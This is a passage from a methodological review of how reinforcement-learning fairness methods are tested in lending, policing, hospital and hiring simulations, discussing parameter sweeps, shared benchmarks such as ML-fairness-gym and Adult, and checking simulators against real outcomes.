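The 64 worlds differ in how much the rules favour one group. The measure was close to zero where the rules favoured neither group and grew as the advantage grew, so it detects unfair rules in these worlds. A nonzero value shows that the rules are unfair, but unfair rules can also give a value of zero. For example, if group 1 gains 4 points more than group 0 at low scores and 4 fewer at high scores, and half of group 0 is at each level, the differences cancel out.

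The paper compared learning algorithms in four settings rather than in all 64 worlds of the sweep. It used one setting with unfair dynamics and one with fair dynamics in each of two environments, lending and attention allocation. In the unfair lending world, an algorithm that had to treat both groups identically performed worst. The paper's own algorithm, which allows different treatment to make up for unfair dynamics, had the smallest gap in returns at a similar profit. In the fair lending world, one group started with slightly better scores, and the difference grew under identical treatment. These results suggest that equal treatment can lead to unequal outcomes both when the dynamics are unfair and when the groups start out unequal, but they come from only a few settings.

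*FairSense* varied far more of the lending problem, covering all 768 combinations of two lending policies, eight costs to the bank of a default, four score gains for repayment, four score losses for default and three versions of how scores shift. It then fitted a regression to find which choices most affected the largest rise in the approval gap during a run.

The choice of policy, between maximising profit and equal opportunity, explained about 77% of the variation. The cost of a default, alone and in combination with the policy, explained another 17%, while the score loss for default explained about 1% on its own. In a similar analysis of predictive policing, how often police discover incidents outside the predicted hotspots explained the most variation, at 69%, so a police department that could study only one unknown should probably start with that rate.

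However, these percentages depend on the ranges the researchers chose. If a factor's effect is roughly linear, tripling its range multiplies the variance it causes by nine. The score loss for default might have looked much more important if the sweep had included larger losses. The percentages also leave out the effects of hidden traits, competing lenders and applicants who give up, because the lending sweep had no settings for them.

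*FairSense* found that the profit-maximising policy was fairer than equal opportunity, but it measured only how much the approval gap grew after the first step. Suppose the gap starts at 30 percentage points under profit maximisation and peaks at 31, while under equal opportunity it starts at 10 and peaks at 14. The profit-maximising policy would get the better result, with a rise of 1 point against 4, although its gap is more than twice as large throughout. Measuring growth is reasonable for studying whether a feedback loop makes matters worse, but it is a poor basis for calling one policy fairer than another.

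### Searching for failures

A program can search for the conditions under which a policy fails instead of testing a fixed list of settings. *FairTest* (Wang and Xie, 2026) does this for teams of software agents in simple games. It covers fairness between team members rather than demographic groups, but the method could be adapted to lending simulations.

They measure fairness with Jain's index, which for N agents with rewards x₁ to x_N is

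(Σxᵢ)² / (N · Σxᵢ²).

With three agents, the index is 1 if all of them receive the same reward, 0.67 if two split the whole reward equally, and 0.33 if one gets it all. In a game where three agents have to cover three landmarks, a result of 0.80 or less counts as a failure. The program runs the trained agents, predicts which runs are likely to be unfair, and creates new runs by changing the agents' positions and speeds partway through those runs.

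For one trained team in the landmark game, random testing found an average of 84 failures in 18,000 runs, or about 0.5%. MASTest, an existing search tool designed for other kinds of failure, found an average of 1.0 failures, and FairTest found 1,126.5. Someone using only MASTest might have concluded that the team almost never shares rewards unfairly.

FairTest's advantage over its rivals is less certain than it appears from these numbers, because it may have used more runs than they did. All the methods were supposed to have the same budget of 18,000 runs, but FairTest reportedly found an average of more than 20,000 failures in another game. Its three rounds also start with 7,500 runs each, for a total of 22,500, which exceeds the budget. Still, extra runs cannot explain the whole difference in the landmark game, because random testing would have found only about 170 failures there even with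 twice as many runs.

FairTest's count also doesn't estimate how often the team fails in normal play, because the program alters the game to find failures. The 0.5% from random testing is a better guide to that.

### What a sweep can rule out

A single failure refutes the claim that a method never widens the gap between two groups, but a method that succeeds in every test could still fail elsewhere. There are limits, though, to what either a failure or a series of successes can show.

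A reported failure may be a false alarm. If each of 768 settings had a 1% chance of looking like a failure through bad luck, a sweep would produce about eight false failures. Researchers should therefore rerun the failing settings with new random seeds. They should also check the code and ask whether the setting is plausible. A method that fails only when a default wipes out a borrower's entire credit score may still be usable.

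Sweeps can also support a claim that a method rarely fails. Suppose researchers draw 300 settings at random from a stated range and the method fails in none of them. If its true failure rate in that range were 1% or more, there would have been less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures. The result is good evidence that failures are rare within the range, but it provides no evidence about settings outside the range.

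Ruling out failures completely usually takes mathematics as well. If a theorem shows that a gap can only grow as the default penalty rises, testing the harshest penalty covers all the milder ones. Without such a result, researchers need a limit on how much the gap can change between neighbouring settings, which the simulation lemma provides. At a discount factor of 0.99, keeping the error in a gap below 5 points would require testing values of a repayment probability about 0.05 percentage points apart, or about 190 values across a range of 10 percentage points. Seven credit scores, each with its own uncertain repayment probability, would require nearly 10¹⁶ combinations, even ignoring errors in the rewards.

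Researchers can save time by testing fewer combinations, but they may miss failures that way. *FairSense* also tested 33 of its 768 lending settings, chosen to include every possible pair of values. This cut the computing time from 2.3 hours to 6 minutes and identified much the same important factors. But the 33 settings could easily miss a failure that occurs only when three or more particular values coincide.

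A sweep of the simulation's settings, however fine, can't test a process that the simulation leaves out. Even if all 768 lending settings were free of failures, a bank could still run into trouble because refused applicants stop applying, which the simulation doesn't model.

### When simulations agree

*FairSense* did not check its simulations against the real world. Its developers say that the deployments needed to do so would be extremely difficult and ethically questionable, and that they know of no suitable data. They cite agreement with earlier work as partial support. Like Liu and colleagues, they found that equal opportunity can lead to long-term unfairness. They also found, like Ensign and colleagues, that concentrating on discoveries in crime hotspots makes the allocation of police less fair.

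This support is weak because *FairSense* based its lending and policing simulations partly on those same two papers. If the earlier rules about how scores respond to loans are wrong, the new simulation is likely to be wrong in the same way. The agreement shows mainly that the program works as intended and that the result holds under the changes the developers made. It does not fully show even this for lending, because Liu and colleagues studied changes in average scores, while *FairSense* studied growth in the approval gap.

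Agreement between two studies is stronger evidence when the studies are independent. Suppose each has an 80% chance of being right about whether a policy widens the gap, and that before seeing them we thought both answers equally likely. If the studies are independent and agree, the chance that they are right rises to 94% (0.64 out of 0.64 + 0.04). If the second study's assumptions are so close to the first's that it was bound to agree, the chance stays at 80%. Most real cases are somewhere in between. Several of the lending simulations described so far are based on Liu and colleagues' model of loans and scores, so they should be counted as far fewer independent studies than there are simulations.

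Agreement between simulations is more convincing when they differ on the assumption in doubt. In Dankloff and colleagues' simulation, long-term counterfactual fairness had almost the same low unfairness whether or not refused applicants could leave. For someone worried about applicants leaving, that comparison is more informative than several more simulations in which everybody stays. Disagreement can be just as useful, because if two simulations differ in only one rule and rank two policies differently, researchers know which rule to investigate with real data.

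## One established benchmark or several

Many of the results so far come from versions of one toolkit's environments. Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues defend this choice. They acknowledge that their simulated problems are simplified and that the field needs more sophisticated benchmarks, but say developing them is beyond their paper's scope. They therefore used and extended what they call "the only well-established benchmark in this area", and list four other recent papers that used it.

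This is a reasonable position for researchers whose contribution is a learning method. Building a credible model of borrowers is a research project in itself, and a team that designed both the method and its test would have trouble persuading anyone that the test was neutral. But "well-established" only means that other researchers use the benchmark, and four papers is a small number. The benchmark could still measure the wrong thing.

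ML-fairness-gym's FAQ rules out leaderboards because different notions of fairness, and success in meeting them, are often hard to compare. In the lending comparison, plain PPO earned the bank more than the fair learning methods did but left a far wider recall gap. Ranking these methods on a leaderboard would require deciding how much profit a percentage point of recall is worth, and a bank and a borrower might well disagree about that.

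The FAQ accepts comparison in principle, and calls for published settings and seeds partly for that reason. Still, the toolkit is hardly a benchmark in the usual sense. Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024), in *Can we hop in general?*, define a benchmark as software or data with guidelines for standard use and predefined measures that allow a ranking. ML-fairness-gym leaves the goal and the measures to the user. Later papers turned it into a benchmark by choosing a goal and measures, but not all of them made the same choices.

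### What a shared benchmark offers

A shared benchmark is useful mainly because it makes results from different papers comparable. *Open RL Benchmark* (2024), which presents a shared collection of reinforcement learning experiments, explains that researchers without reference results must rerun other teams' methods themselves, and that poor documentation, changing software and a shortage of computing power can make this difficult.

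A shared benchmark also limits authors' freedom to pick an environment that favors their method. This matters more for simulations than for data sets, because whoever writes a simulator decides how the borrowers behave. Suppose two methods are equally good overall and each has an even chance of winning in any environment. An author who tries five unrelated environments and reports only the best result has a 97% chance of finding at least one win (1 − 0.5⁵). An author can do this without being dishonest, because it is easy to believe that the environment where one's own method works is the one that represents the problem best.

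Heavy use can also expose flaws. COMPAS is a commercial tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published data on people whom the tool had scored in Broward County, Florida, and the data became a standard test for fair classifiers. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) showed that ProPublica had applied a two-year cutoff to people who did not reoffend but not to those who did. The data therefore contained too many reoffenders, which inflated the recidivism rate. If one team had built the data for one paper, probably nobody would have looked closely enough to notice the error.

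Cost also matters. Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues tested nine learning methods in three main environments with ten seeds each, for a total of 270 training runs. Each run took one to two hours on a cloud computer with a graphics card, so all of them would take between 11 and 23 days on one such machine. A small university group can afford that, but it probably could not also afford to build and maintain a detailed simulator.

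### What it costs

The drawback of sharing a benchmark is that everyone's results depend on the same assumptions. If the lending environment contains an unrealistic rule, every method tuned on it may exploit that rule, and comparing methods within the environment will not expose the problem.

Yu and colleagues' attention experiment illustrates how much a result can depend on one setting. Besides their own A-PPO, they tested Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), an established algorithm that maximises reward subject to explicit limits, in this case on unfairness. CPO performed poorly when the agency had six units of attention for five sites. With ten sites and the same six units, it was about as fair as A-PPO and earned more reward early in the run. Readers who saw only the five-site version would have concluded that CPO was a bad choice for this kind of problem.

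Research on fairness in classifiers can help show whether the benefits outweigh this drawback, because researchers in that field have relied on a few shared data sets for years despite having many alternatives. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* covers 558 articles from 2014 to mid-2021, which used 226 data sets. Adult, a set of American census records, appeared in 118 articles, COMPAS in 81 and German Credit in 35. More than 100 data sets appeared in only one article each, partly because some were not public.

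### The Adult data and an arbitrary threshold

The task in Adult is to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, using survey data from 1994. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) counted more than 300 fairness papers that used the Adult dataset. They wanted to know how much the results depended on the $50,000 threshold, but the public version records only whether each person's income was above it. They went back to the original survey and rebuilt a closely matching dataset with exact incomes.

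The $50,000 threshold was unusually high. Median income was $26,000, and 76% of the population, 88% of Black people and 89% of women earned less than $50,000. A program that predicted "below $50,000" for everyone would therefore be right about nearly nine in ten Black people and women. This explains why a standard model is more accurate on this benchmark for Black people (91.4%) and women (92.7%) than for the whole population (85%), even though models often do worse on historically disadvantaged groups.

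Ding and colleagues then varied the income threshold from $6,000 to $70,000 and applied three methods for making a classifier fair. Achieving demographic parity or equal opportunity reduced accuracy considerably more with a threshold near $25,000 than with one near $50,000, probably because few people in any group earned over $50,000, so equalising the rates meant changing few predictions. With one of the methods, enforcing demographic parity also led to larger violations of equal opportunity as the threshold rose.

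The income threshold chosen for Adult in the 1990s made fairness appear to require a smaller loss of accuracy than it would have at a more typical income, and this affected every method tested on the data. Ding and colleagues found the problem by changing the benchmark, and comparing more methods on Adult would not have exposed it.

The payoffs in the lending environment may have a similar effect. Like the $50,000 threshold, the low cost of a default in Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues' version is a single number that affects how much performance every method appears to lose by being fair.

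### COMPAS and the pressure to conform

The criticism of COMPAS is more fundamental because it concerns what the data mean. *It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) finds errors or bias in the outcomes, racial categories, background variables and selection of people in data from such risk assessment tools. For example, the data record new arrests rather than new offences, so equal recall may not be fair if the police watch one group more closely.

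They also describe what happens when researchers treat such data as a mere test bed. Some papers apply equal opportunity as if a "high-risk" prediction were the favourable outcome, because it is the positive label in the data. Equal opportunity would then guarantee that reoffenders in both groups have an equal chance of the worse outcome, which is almost the reverse of the criterion's purpose. One member of the team had noticed this several times when reviewing papers for leading conferences.

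Bao and colleagues blame the publication process for keeping the benchmark in use. A well-known paper tests its method on some data, later papers repeat the test to allow comparison, and reviewers come to expect it. Authors who leave it out risk rejection. Researchers also sometimes add an experiment on new data in the week or less they have to answer reviewers, and COMPAS is convenient for this because it is free and quick to download. Bao and colleagues base this account on experience and argument, not on a count of rejected papers, but other researchers' explanations for their choice of data fit it. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) accepts the criticism but still reports results on COMPAS because it improves on a method that an earlier paper had tested there. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), a thesis on reliable machine learning, acknowledges the problems with all three popular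 data sets but includes them because they serve as a de facto benchmark.

German Credit shows that researchers can keep using flawed data after the flaw is known. The data describe people who borrowed from a German bank between 1973 and 1975, and many papers use them to study fairness between men and women. But single men have the same code as women who are or were married, so nobody can reliably recover a borrower's sex from the data. A corrected description appeared in 2019, yet *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* found papers that still used the sex variable years later. The bank had also granted loans to everyone in the data, so the selective labels problem affects this benchmark too.

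This history weakens the argument that sharing a benchmark exposes its flaws. Researchers did find the flaws, but it took three years for COMPAS and, for Adult, twelve years from its first use in fairness research. Many papers kept using the data afterwards. The survey still finds some merit in these data sets because they come from real human processes and their use suggests that nobody made up the data to fit the algorithm. But it recommends scepticism towards any broad claim about the real world based on them.

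Not all of this carries over to simulations. A simulator cannot mislabel an arrest as an offence, because its code determines who offends. Bao and colleagues advise reviewers to encourage well-designed simulations when authors use COMPAS only to meet an expectation of real data. But reviewers can come to expect a particular simulation just as easily. Authors who leave the lending environment out of a paper on long-term fairness may already need to explain why.

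### How many runs a ranking needs

Even a benchmark with sensible assumptions may not rank methods reliably. In *Position*, a paper on the limits of benchmarking in reinforcement learning, Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) ran each of eight standard algorithms about 334,000 times in each of 14 classic environments. This gave them a close approximation of each algorithm's true performance. They then drew small samples from these runs, treated each sample as an ordinary study, and checked how often the usual 95% confidence intervals contained the right answer.

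The intervals failed too often with few runs, so Jordan and colleagues advise against relying on them with fewer than 100 runs of each algorithm in each environment. Influential papers have used one, three or five. Even with 100 runs, the intervals were about 0.15 wide on average, where scores generally lie between 0 and 1. Identifying the best algorithm could take 1,000 runs or more under a scoring rule that prevents an algorithm from winning just because the environments are weighted in its favor.

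These figures apply to average scores across many environments, so a study with ten seeds can still be useful. Fewer than 100 runs are enough to show that plain PPO's recall gap is far larger than ELBERT-PO's. The figures matter for comparisons between methods that perform similarly, such as the fair learning methods. Repeating Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues' main experiments on one machine would take about four to seven months with 100 seeds and at least three years with 1,000. The benchmark is therefore practical for showing large effects, but ranking methods that perform similarly takes much more computing time.

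Jordan and colleagues also found that using more environments tended to reduce the uncertainty in the average scores, which is a reason to use several regardless of how realistic they are. However, they mainly recommend spending less effort on ranking algorithms and more on controlled experiments that explain how an algorithm works. Of 144 non-theoretical reinforcement learning papers at NeurIPS 2022, a major machine learning conference, 91% compared performance on benchmarks and only 35% included an explanatory experiment. Jordan and colleagues would keep benchmarks to check that an idea also works outside a controlled experiment.

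### One name, several programs

The argument for using a single benchmark depends on such a benchmark existing. The table shows how papers comparing learning methods have set up the toolkit's problems.

| Paper | Environments | Settings and changes |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Lending, attention, infectious disease | Six units of attention for five or ten sites; outbreaks start with the best-connected person |
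| *Adapting Static Fairness to Sequential Decision-Making* | Lending, attention, infectious disease | 30 units of attention for five sites; fairness judged on totals over the run |
| *What Hides behind Unfairness?* | Lending, attention | Rules that favour one group to varying degrees |
| Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues | Lending, college admissions | Rewritten program; versions with a hidden repayment trait and with ten groups; admissions with limited budgets, where admitted applicants leave |
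| Lear and Zhang | Lending | Three sets of starting scores; repayment rates from real loan data; scores that drift |

Lending is the only problem that appears in every row, but the lending agents do not all have the same information. Yu and colleagues' bank sees an applicant's credit score and group. Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues' bank also sees the shares of the applicant's past loans that were repaid and defaulted on, which is especially useful when repayment depends on a hidden trait.

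These changes weaken the argument that a standard benchmark prevents authors from choosing a favourable world, although some are improvements and authors usually disclose them. Yu and colleagues write that they started the outbreak with the best-connected person "for the most interesting results". Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues describe their programs as accurate re-implementations of the toolkit, yet call their own admissions environment "substantially different" from the original. Their method had its clearest advantage over ELBERT-PO in that environment. There is no sign that they designed it to favour their method, and making early decisions matter more is sensible for a study of long-term fairness.

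Results from a simulated robot suggest that such differences can matter a great deal. Two widely used software collections each contain a version of the Hopper, a one-legged robot that has to hop forward without falling over. Voelcker and colleagues ran the same algorithms on both versions with 30 seeds. In the OpenAI Gym version, two algorithms that learn a model of the robot's world did as well as or better than SAC, a popular algorithm that learns without one. In DeepMind's version, SAC did poorly and the other two earned no reward.

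The two versions differ in the number of joints, the reward and whether a fall ends the attempt. Voelcker and colleagues suspected that ending the attempt after a fall mattered, so they removed that rule from the Gym version. One of the model-learning algorithms then struggled, but the other did about as well as before, so the rule cannot be the whole explanation. Without this test, researchers could easily have blamed the most visible difference.

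Rankings sometimes stay the same when a benchmark changes. Voelcker and colleagues note that image classifiers kept their ranking on a new version of the test for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Nobody can tell in advance whether rankings in the lending environment will hold too. In a 2026 comparison, changing the payoffs and hiding the outcomes of refused applicants removed most of the advantage that A-PPO and ELBERT-PO have over plain PPO in Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues' version.

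The field therefore seems to have the disadvantages of both a single benchmark and several. The different versions mostly share the same basic account of how loans change credit scores, so they can all be wrong in the same way. But they differ enough in payoffs, information and measures that readers cannot safely compare numbers across papers.

### A common core with declared variations

It would be better if all researchers first tested their methods in the same program, with the same settings, measures and version number. They would then test them on a published list of variations, each changing one assumption, such as the cost of a default, the presence of a hidden trait or what the bank learns about refused applicants. The shared program would make results comparable, and the variations would show how far those results depend on its assumptions.

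Ding and colleagues built something similar for census data. They defined five prediction tasks, one of which keeps the $50,000 threshold so that it can replace Adult. Each task is available for every American state and Puerto Rico in each of five years, which gives 255 versions per task. The effects of fairness methods varied greatly between states. When a model trained in one state made predictions in another, both accuracy and fairness could improve or worsen. When a model was used in a later year, the fairness measures were more stable than accuracy. A single national data set would not have shown this difference between moving a model to a new place and using it in a later year.

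Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues' version of the lending problem would be a poor core with its present payoffs, which let a bank approve everyone at little cost. A version in which a default costs four times what a repaid loan earns would distinguish better between methods. The maintainers would also have to replace the core once several methods reach the best possible score.

The computing required is substantial but not prohibitive. If a team compares five methods, with 100 runs each in the core environment and ten each in each of six variations, it needs 800 runs, which would take one to two months on one machine at the speed Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues report. Tuning could nearly double this, because trying 20 settings for each method in all seven environments would add 700 runs. A team could avoid most of these extra runs by tuning only in the core and keeping the same settings everywhere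 else. The results would then measure how well a method copes with conditions its users did not prepare for, which may be more useful to a bank. Researchers would need to state which approach they took.

People who did not develop a method should draw up the list of variations it is tested on, and every paper should report all the results. Otherwise researchers could again pick the environment that suits their method. Averaging the results into one score would also be a mistake. The average would depend on how many variations of each kind were on the list, and it could hide harm to one group in one environment if the method did well in the other six. A table with one row per variation avoids this, and it is consistent with the reason ML-fairness-gym's developers gave for having no leaderboard.

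The variations would also fill gaps left when each team chooses its own tests. For example, the 2026 comparison with missing outcomes left out Bisimulator. With a common list, the Bisimulator paper would have included that test.

A list of variations can only cover assumptions someone has thought to question. If the core has one bank and nobody adds a variation with two, every result will leave out competition between lenders. Simulators that other teams build from different starting points, such as the newer MAFE environments, are more likely to expose such an omission. Their results are harder to compare with one another, so they would be more useful for checking a ranking from the common core than for producing their own.

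## More detailed simulators and checks against real outcomes

Several teams have built simulators with more detail than ML-fairness-gym's environments and often describe them as more realistic, which can mean three things. A simulator may start from real data, such as the incomes and credit scores of actual borrowers. The people in it may respond to decisions as real people do, for instance with credit scores that rise by the right amount when they repay a loan. The other institutions in it, such as insurers or rival lenders, may behave like real ones. Real starting data are the easiest to get, because researchers can often download them. But long-term fairness depends mostly on how people respond, since their responses determine how a policy changes the gap between two groups.

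### Real data with assumed responses

*Long-Term Fairness with Unknown Dynamics* (Yin, Raab and colleagues, 2023) studies a decision-maker that repeatedly accepts or rejects people from two groups without knowing how its decisions will change them. In some experiments, the link between people's features and their qualification comes from the Adult census data. When the share of qualified people in a group changes, the simulator adjusts the group's features to match.

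The rule for how that share changes, called replicator dynamics, comes from evolutionary game theory, not from data. Under this rule, a behavior spreads if its payoff is above average. Suppose, with invented payoffs, that 40% of a group is qualified, and that the payoff is 1.2 for being qualified and 1.0 for being unqualified. The average payoff is 1.08, so the qualified share rises to 0.4 × 1.2/1.08 = 44%. If the effort of qualifying lowers its payoff to 0.9, the share falls to 37.5% instead. Adult comes from a survey of people at one point in time, so researchers cannot use it to determine which payoff is right.

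With the Adult features, policies that optimised only the current round made the groups' qualification rates diverge, while two reinforcement learning algorithms led both groups to high rates. In some of the other experiments, Yin and colleagues assume that accepting more people lowers the share who become qualified, which Zhang and colleagues' model calls the "lack of motivation" effect. A simulator with the opposite "leg-up" effect might favour a much more generous policy.

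The results are good evidence that planning ahead can help under replicator dynamics. They are weaker evidence that the algorithms could learn real dynamics during deployment, because each training run starts from a randomly chosen population, and a bank cannot start again with new borrowers. Yin and colleagues say that nobody can truly validate such methods without deploying them on real populations, which may be impractical and unethical.

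Research on self-driving cars shows that a simulator can look realistic and still respond badly. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) compared Vista and Epona, two AI models that generate video of traffic and could serve as test worlds for driving software. The model with the better video quality was worse at following driving commands, so a developer who chose by appearance would have picked the less suitable test world. Similarly, real credit scores can make a lending simulator look convincing even if its simulated borrowers don't respond correctly to being refused a loan.

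### Several institutions in one simulator

Lazri, Nakra and colleagues (2025), in *MAFE*, add more decision-makers. The name stands for multi-agent fair environments, and there are three of them.

| Environment | Decision-makers | Starting data | A rule the developers chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | A bank's admissions, payout and debt-management departments | Loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending company | Repaying a loan adds 100 points to a credit score, and defaulting takes away 100 |
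| Healthcare | An insurer, a hospital and a central planner | Medical expenditure survey | Being uninsured adds 40 percentage points to the chance of falling ill at each step |
| Education | A university's admissions and budget offices, employers and a central planner | Higher education survey | A mentor adds at least 0.3 to a student's initial grade average |

Some of the responses are also based on real data. In the loan environment, a regression on past LendingClub loans estimates what share of each instalment a borrower will pay, and a borrower who falls more than 10% behind for two steps in a row defaults. This is better than inventing the repayment probabilities, but the data cover only people who got loans. Lazri and colleagues also resampled the data to widen the differences between groups, so the initial gaps do not match those in the real population.

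The assumed changes in credit score can determine whether a simulated loan helps the borrower. In MAFE, a borrower gains 100 points for repaying and loses 100 for defaulting, so someone with a 60% chance of repaying gains an average of 20 points (0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100). Liu and colleagues assumed a gain of 75 or a loss of 150, which would make the same person lose an average of 15 points. Both simulators start from real credit data, but neither set of score changes was estimated from borrowers' records.

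The first experiments tested one intervention at a time, including debt relief, universal health insurance, scholarships and mentoring. Each improved the outcomes it was supposed to improve. The simulator's rules already make insurance prevent illness and mentoring raise grades, so these results mainly confirm that the simulator works as designed.

Lazri and colleagues then trained all the decision-makers in each environment together. Their algorithm ran 100 randomly chosen sets of policies, kept the best 20%, drew new sets close to those, and repeated this 40 times. In the loan environment, the bank learned to admit nearly everyone and to reduce instalments so that fewer borrowers defaulted. This was partly because the training goal included a high admission rate as well as profit and fairness. Training all three departments together worked better than training one while the others followed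 a fixed policy. A simulator with only an admissions decision could not have shown the benefit of joint training, or of combining easy admission with debt relief.

Unrealistically, every decision-maker in these experiments pursues the same goal, so the insurer gives as much weight as the planner to differences in death rates between regions. Users can give the institutions conflicting goals, but Lazri and colleagues did not test that. The three decision-makers in the loan environment all belong to one bank, so the bank still has no competitors. Lazri and colleagues did not compare any of the results with real outcomes.

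### Hiring, fraud detection and a hospital

Cimpean, Orzan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)*, simulate a company that hires staff and a system that checks card payments for fraud. They extend the MDP with a feedback signal that shows whether a decision was correct, though it may arrive late or only for some people. In hiring, as in lending, only a favourable decision reveals the outcome, but in fraud detection the outcome emerges mainly when the system makes the unfavourable decision to flag a payment.

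Cimpean and colleagues' method learns a range of policies that balance performance and several fairness measures differently, so that people can choose among them afterwards. They found that it produced fairer policies with only a minor loss of performance. They also found that group fairness and individual fairness, which requires similar people to receive similar treatment, do not always occur together. For example, a company that picks half of its male and half of its female applicants by lottery satisfies demographic parity, but it may hire one of two equally good women and reject the other.

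The simulators use real data distributions, which make the applicants and payments more realistic but do not show how today's hiring decisions affect who applies next year. Some of the fairness measures require true outcomes for rejected applicants. Cimpean and colleagues suggest predicting these outcomes from earlier labelled data, an approach that has the same weakness as reject inference in lending.

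The patients in HospitalSim are artificial too. La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues built it to test Fair-PPO in *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026). Fair-PPO is PPO with an added penalty for differences in rewards between groups. One part of the penalty, weighted by α, covers past rewards, and another, weighted by β, covers expected future rewards. Each simulated day lasts 12 hours and brings 300 patients. Some have a physical impairment and need a nurse or a robot to escort them. Three learning agents assign the escorts, choose a ward for each patient and move doctors between wards. The table compares Fair-PPO with plain PPO and with SOTO and FEN, two existing methods for fair learning with several agents. Patients sent to neither the right nor the wrong ward went to a backup ward.

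| Method | Patients treated per day | Gap in rewards | Sent to the right ward | Sent to the wrong ward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair-PPO, α = 0.5, β = 0.25 | 68.7 | 5.31 | 3.8% | 52.4% |
| Fair-PPO, α = 0.25, β = 0.5 | 105.8 | 6.62 | 6.0% | 56.9% |
| PPO | 105.9 | 6.83 | 6.0% | 55.8% |
| SOTO | 240.0 | 9.10 | 27.6% | 51.2% |
| FEN | 223.2 | 11.76 | 19.7% | 61.9% |

The method with the smallest gap also treated the fewest patients. When a hospital treats fewer people, there may be less reward to distribute unequally. Dividing each gap by the number of patients treated, a crude correction, ranks SOTO first and the fairest version of Fair-PPO last. The fairness penalty's effect on efficiency is also uncertain. Plain PPO, which has no such penalty, treated 106 patients a day in these results but only 64 in another set from the same paper, so the drop from 106 to 69 under Fair-PPO could reflect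 differences between training runs.

Every method in the table sent about half of the patients or more to the wrong ward, which no real hospital would tolerate. Even if the simulator's rules are sensible, we can learn little about methods a hospital might use by comparing such policies. La Malfa and colleagues write that the results should stimulate discussion and not serve as "a direct basis for policy".

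### What more detail costs

Adding an institution or a type of behaviour to a simulator can correct a serious omission, but it also adds numbers that someone has to choose. Apart from the starting scores, Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues' lending environment needs about six: two for the repayment probabilities, two for the score changes and two for the bank's payoffs. MAFE's healthcare environment has more than 20, covering the risk and length of illness, the risk of death, the cost of hospital beds and the effect of public health spending.

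Testing every combination of just two plausible values for each of 20 numbers would take over four months at the speed of *FairSense*'s lending sweep. Mistakes are also harder to notice in a more detailed simulator. For example, Lazri and colleagues write that a long wait for a hospital bed affects how soon an illness ends, but their published settings give this effect a weight of zero.

Engineers can avoid some of these choices by using records of things that the simulated decisions do not affect. *Gym4ReaL* (Salaorni, De Paola and colleagues, 2025) offers six realistic reinforcement learning tasks, none of which concerns fairness between groups. One task is to manage a battery in a local power grid. A single battery has little effect on electricity prices, so replaying recorded prices is reasonable. A lending simulator could likewise replay past unemployment rates, but it could not simply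 replay past credit scores, which would have been different under another lending policy.

A detailed simulator is therefore not necessarily more accurate than a simple one. To measure its accuracy, researchers have to compare its output with real outcomes. They can check whether it reproduces past totals, predicts the effect of a policy change, and ranks methods in the same order as their real-world performance.

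### Reproducing past totals

The most basic check is to give the simulator an institution's actual decisions and see whether it reproduces the recorded results. Wang, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues (2026) did this for a large retailer's inventory in *Forecasting from Counterfactual Simulator Rollouts*. Their simulator replays recorded demand, prices and delivery times, and calculates orders, deliveries and inventory levels from them. Its estimates of total deliveries were off by an average of 13.2% in one period and 11.8% in another.

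The simulator was less accurate for individual products. Simulated sales matched real sales closely, but simulated orders explained only 24% of the variation in real orders, and real deliveries were 67% of simulated ones on the best-fitting line. Some of these errors presumably cancelled out in the total.

Errors can also cancel out between demographic groups. Suppose a simulator gives two equally large groups of borrowers a default rate of 10% each, but the real rates are 6% and 14%. The simulator's overall default rate is correct, but it misses the gap between the groups. Researchers can find such errors by checking each group separately.

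A simulator that perfectly matches past data for each group can still be wrong about a new policy. Suppose a bank has always refused applicants from group B with scores below 650 and is considering lowering the threshold to 600. Two simulators could both reproduce every past loan but differ on the applicants between 600 and 650, because the bank has no repayment records for them that would show which simulator is right. In the first simulator 75% of these applicants would repay, and in the second 50%. With Liu and colleagues' score changes, a loan raises their scores by an average of 19 points in the first and lowers them by 38 in the second. If these applicants make up a quarter of group B, and the groups' average scores are 60 points apart, the new policy narrows the gap to about 55 points in the first simulator and widens it to about 69 in the second.

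Selective labels cause the problem here, but more generally, a simulator that fits well under one policy may not fit well under another. Oefinger and colleagues point out that a model trained on recorded driving is reliable only for actions that the recorded drivers took, while the software under test may act differently. Wang and colleagues found that their simulator of the new ordering policy was better calibrated for products that had actually used that policy than for products that had used the old one.

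### Predicting the effect of a new policy

A harder check is to predict the effect of a policy change and then compare the prediction with the result. Wang and colleagues did this in retrospect for two new ordering policies that the retailer had already introduced. One had a year-long randomised deployment covering about 20,000 products, and the other had a three-month deployment covering about 100,000. They ran each new policy in the simulator and trained a forecasting model on the results. They then trained the same kind of model on real records from earlier policies and compared both models' forecasts with the actual deliveries.

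| Average error two weeks ahead | Trained on simulated results of the new policy | Trained on real records of earlier policies |
|---|---|---|
| Year-long deployment | 11.7% ± 2.8 | 14.8% ± 3.1 |
| Three-month deployment | 15.3% ± 7.4 | 27.8% ± 6.3 |

The difference in the year-long deployment could be due to chance, but the difference in the other deployment is unlikely to be. Simulated data predicted results under the new policy at least as well as real but outdated data did, even though the simulator was clearly imperfect. Correcting the forecasts with the first weeks of real results reduced the error further in some cases, by up to 2.5 percentage points. A bank that is about to change its lending policy has the same kind of problem, because its records describe the old policy.

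The success may not carry over to lending, however, because a lending simulator has to predict how people behave after a loan or a refusal. Much of an inventory simulator only applies known rules, such as that an order arrives after its delivery time and a shop cannot sell more than it has.

Wang and colleagues also forecast a total, and the same percentage error can distort a difference between groups far more. If the real default rates are 10% and 14%, the gap is 4 points. With an error of up to 12% in each rate, the predicted gap could be anywhere from 1.1 to 6.9 points.

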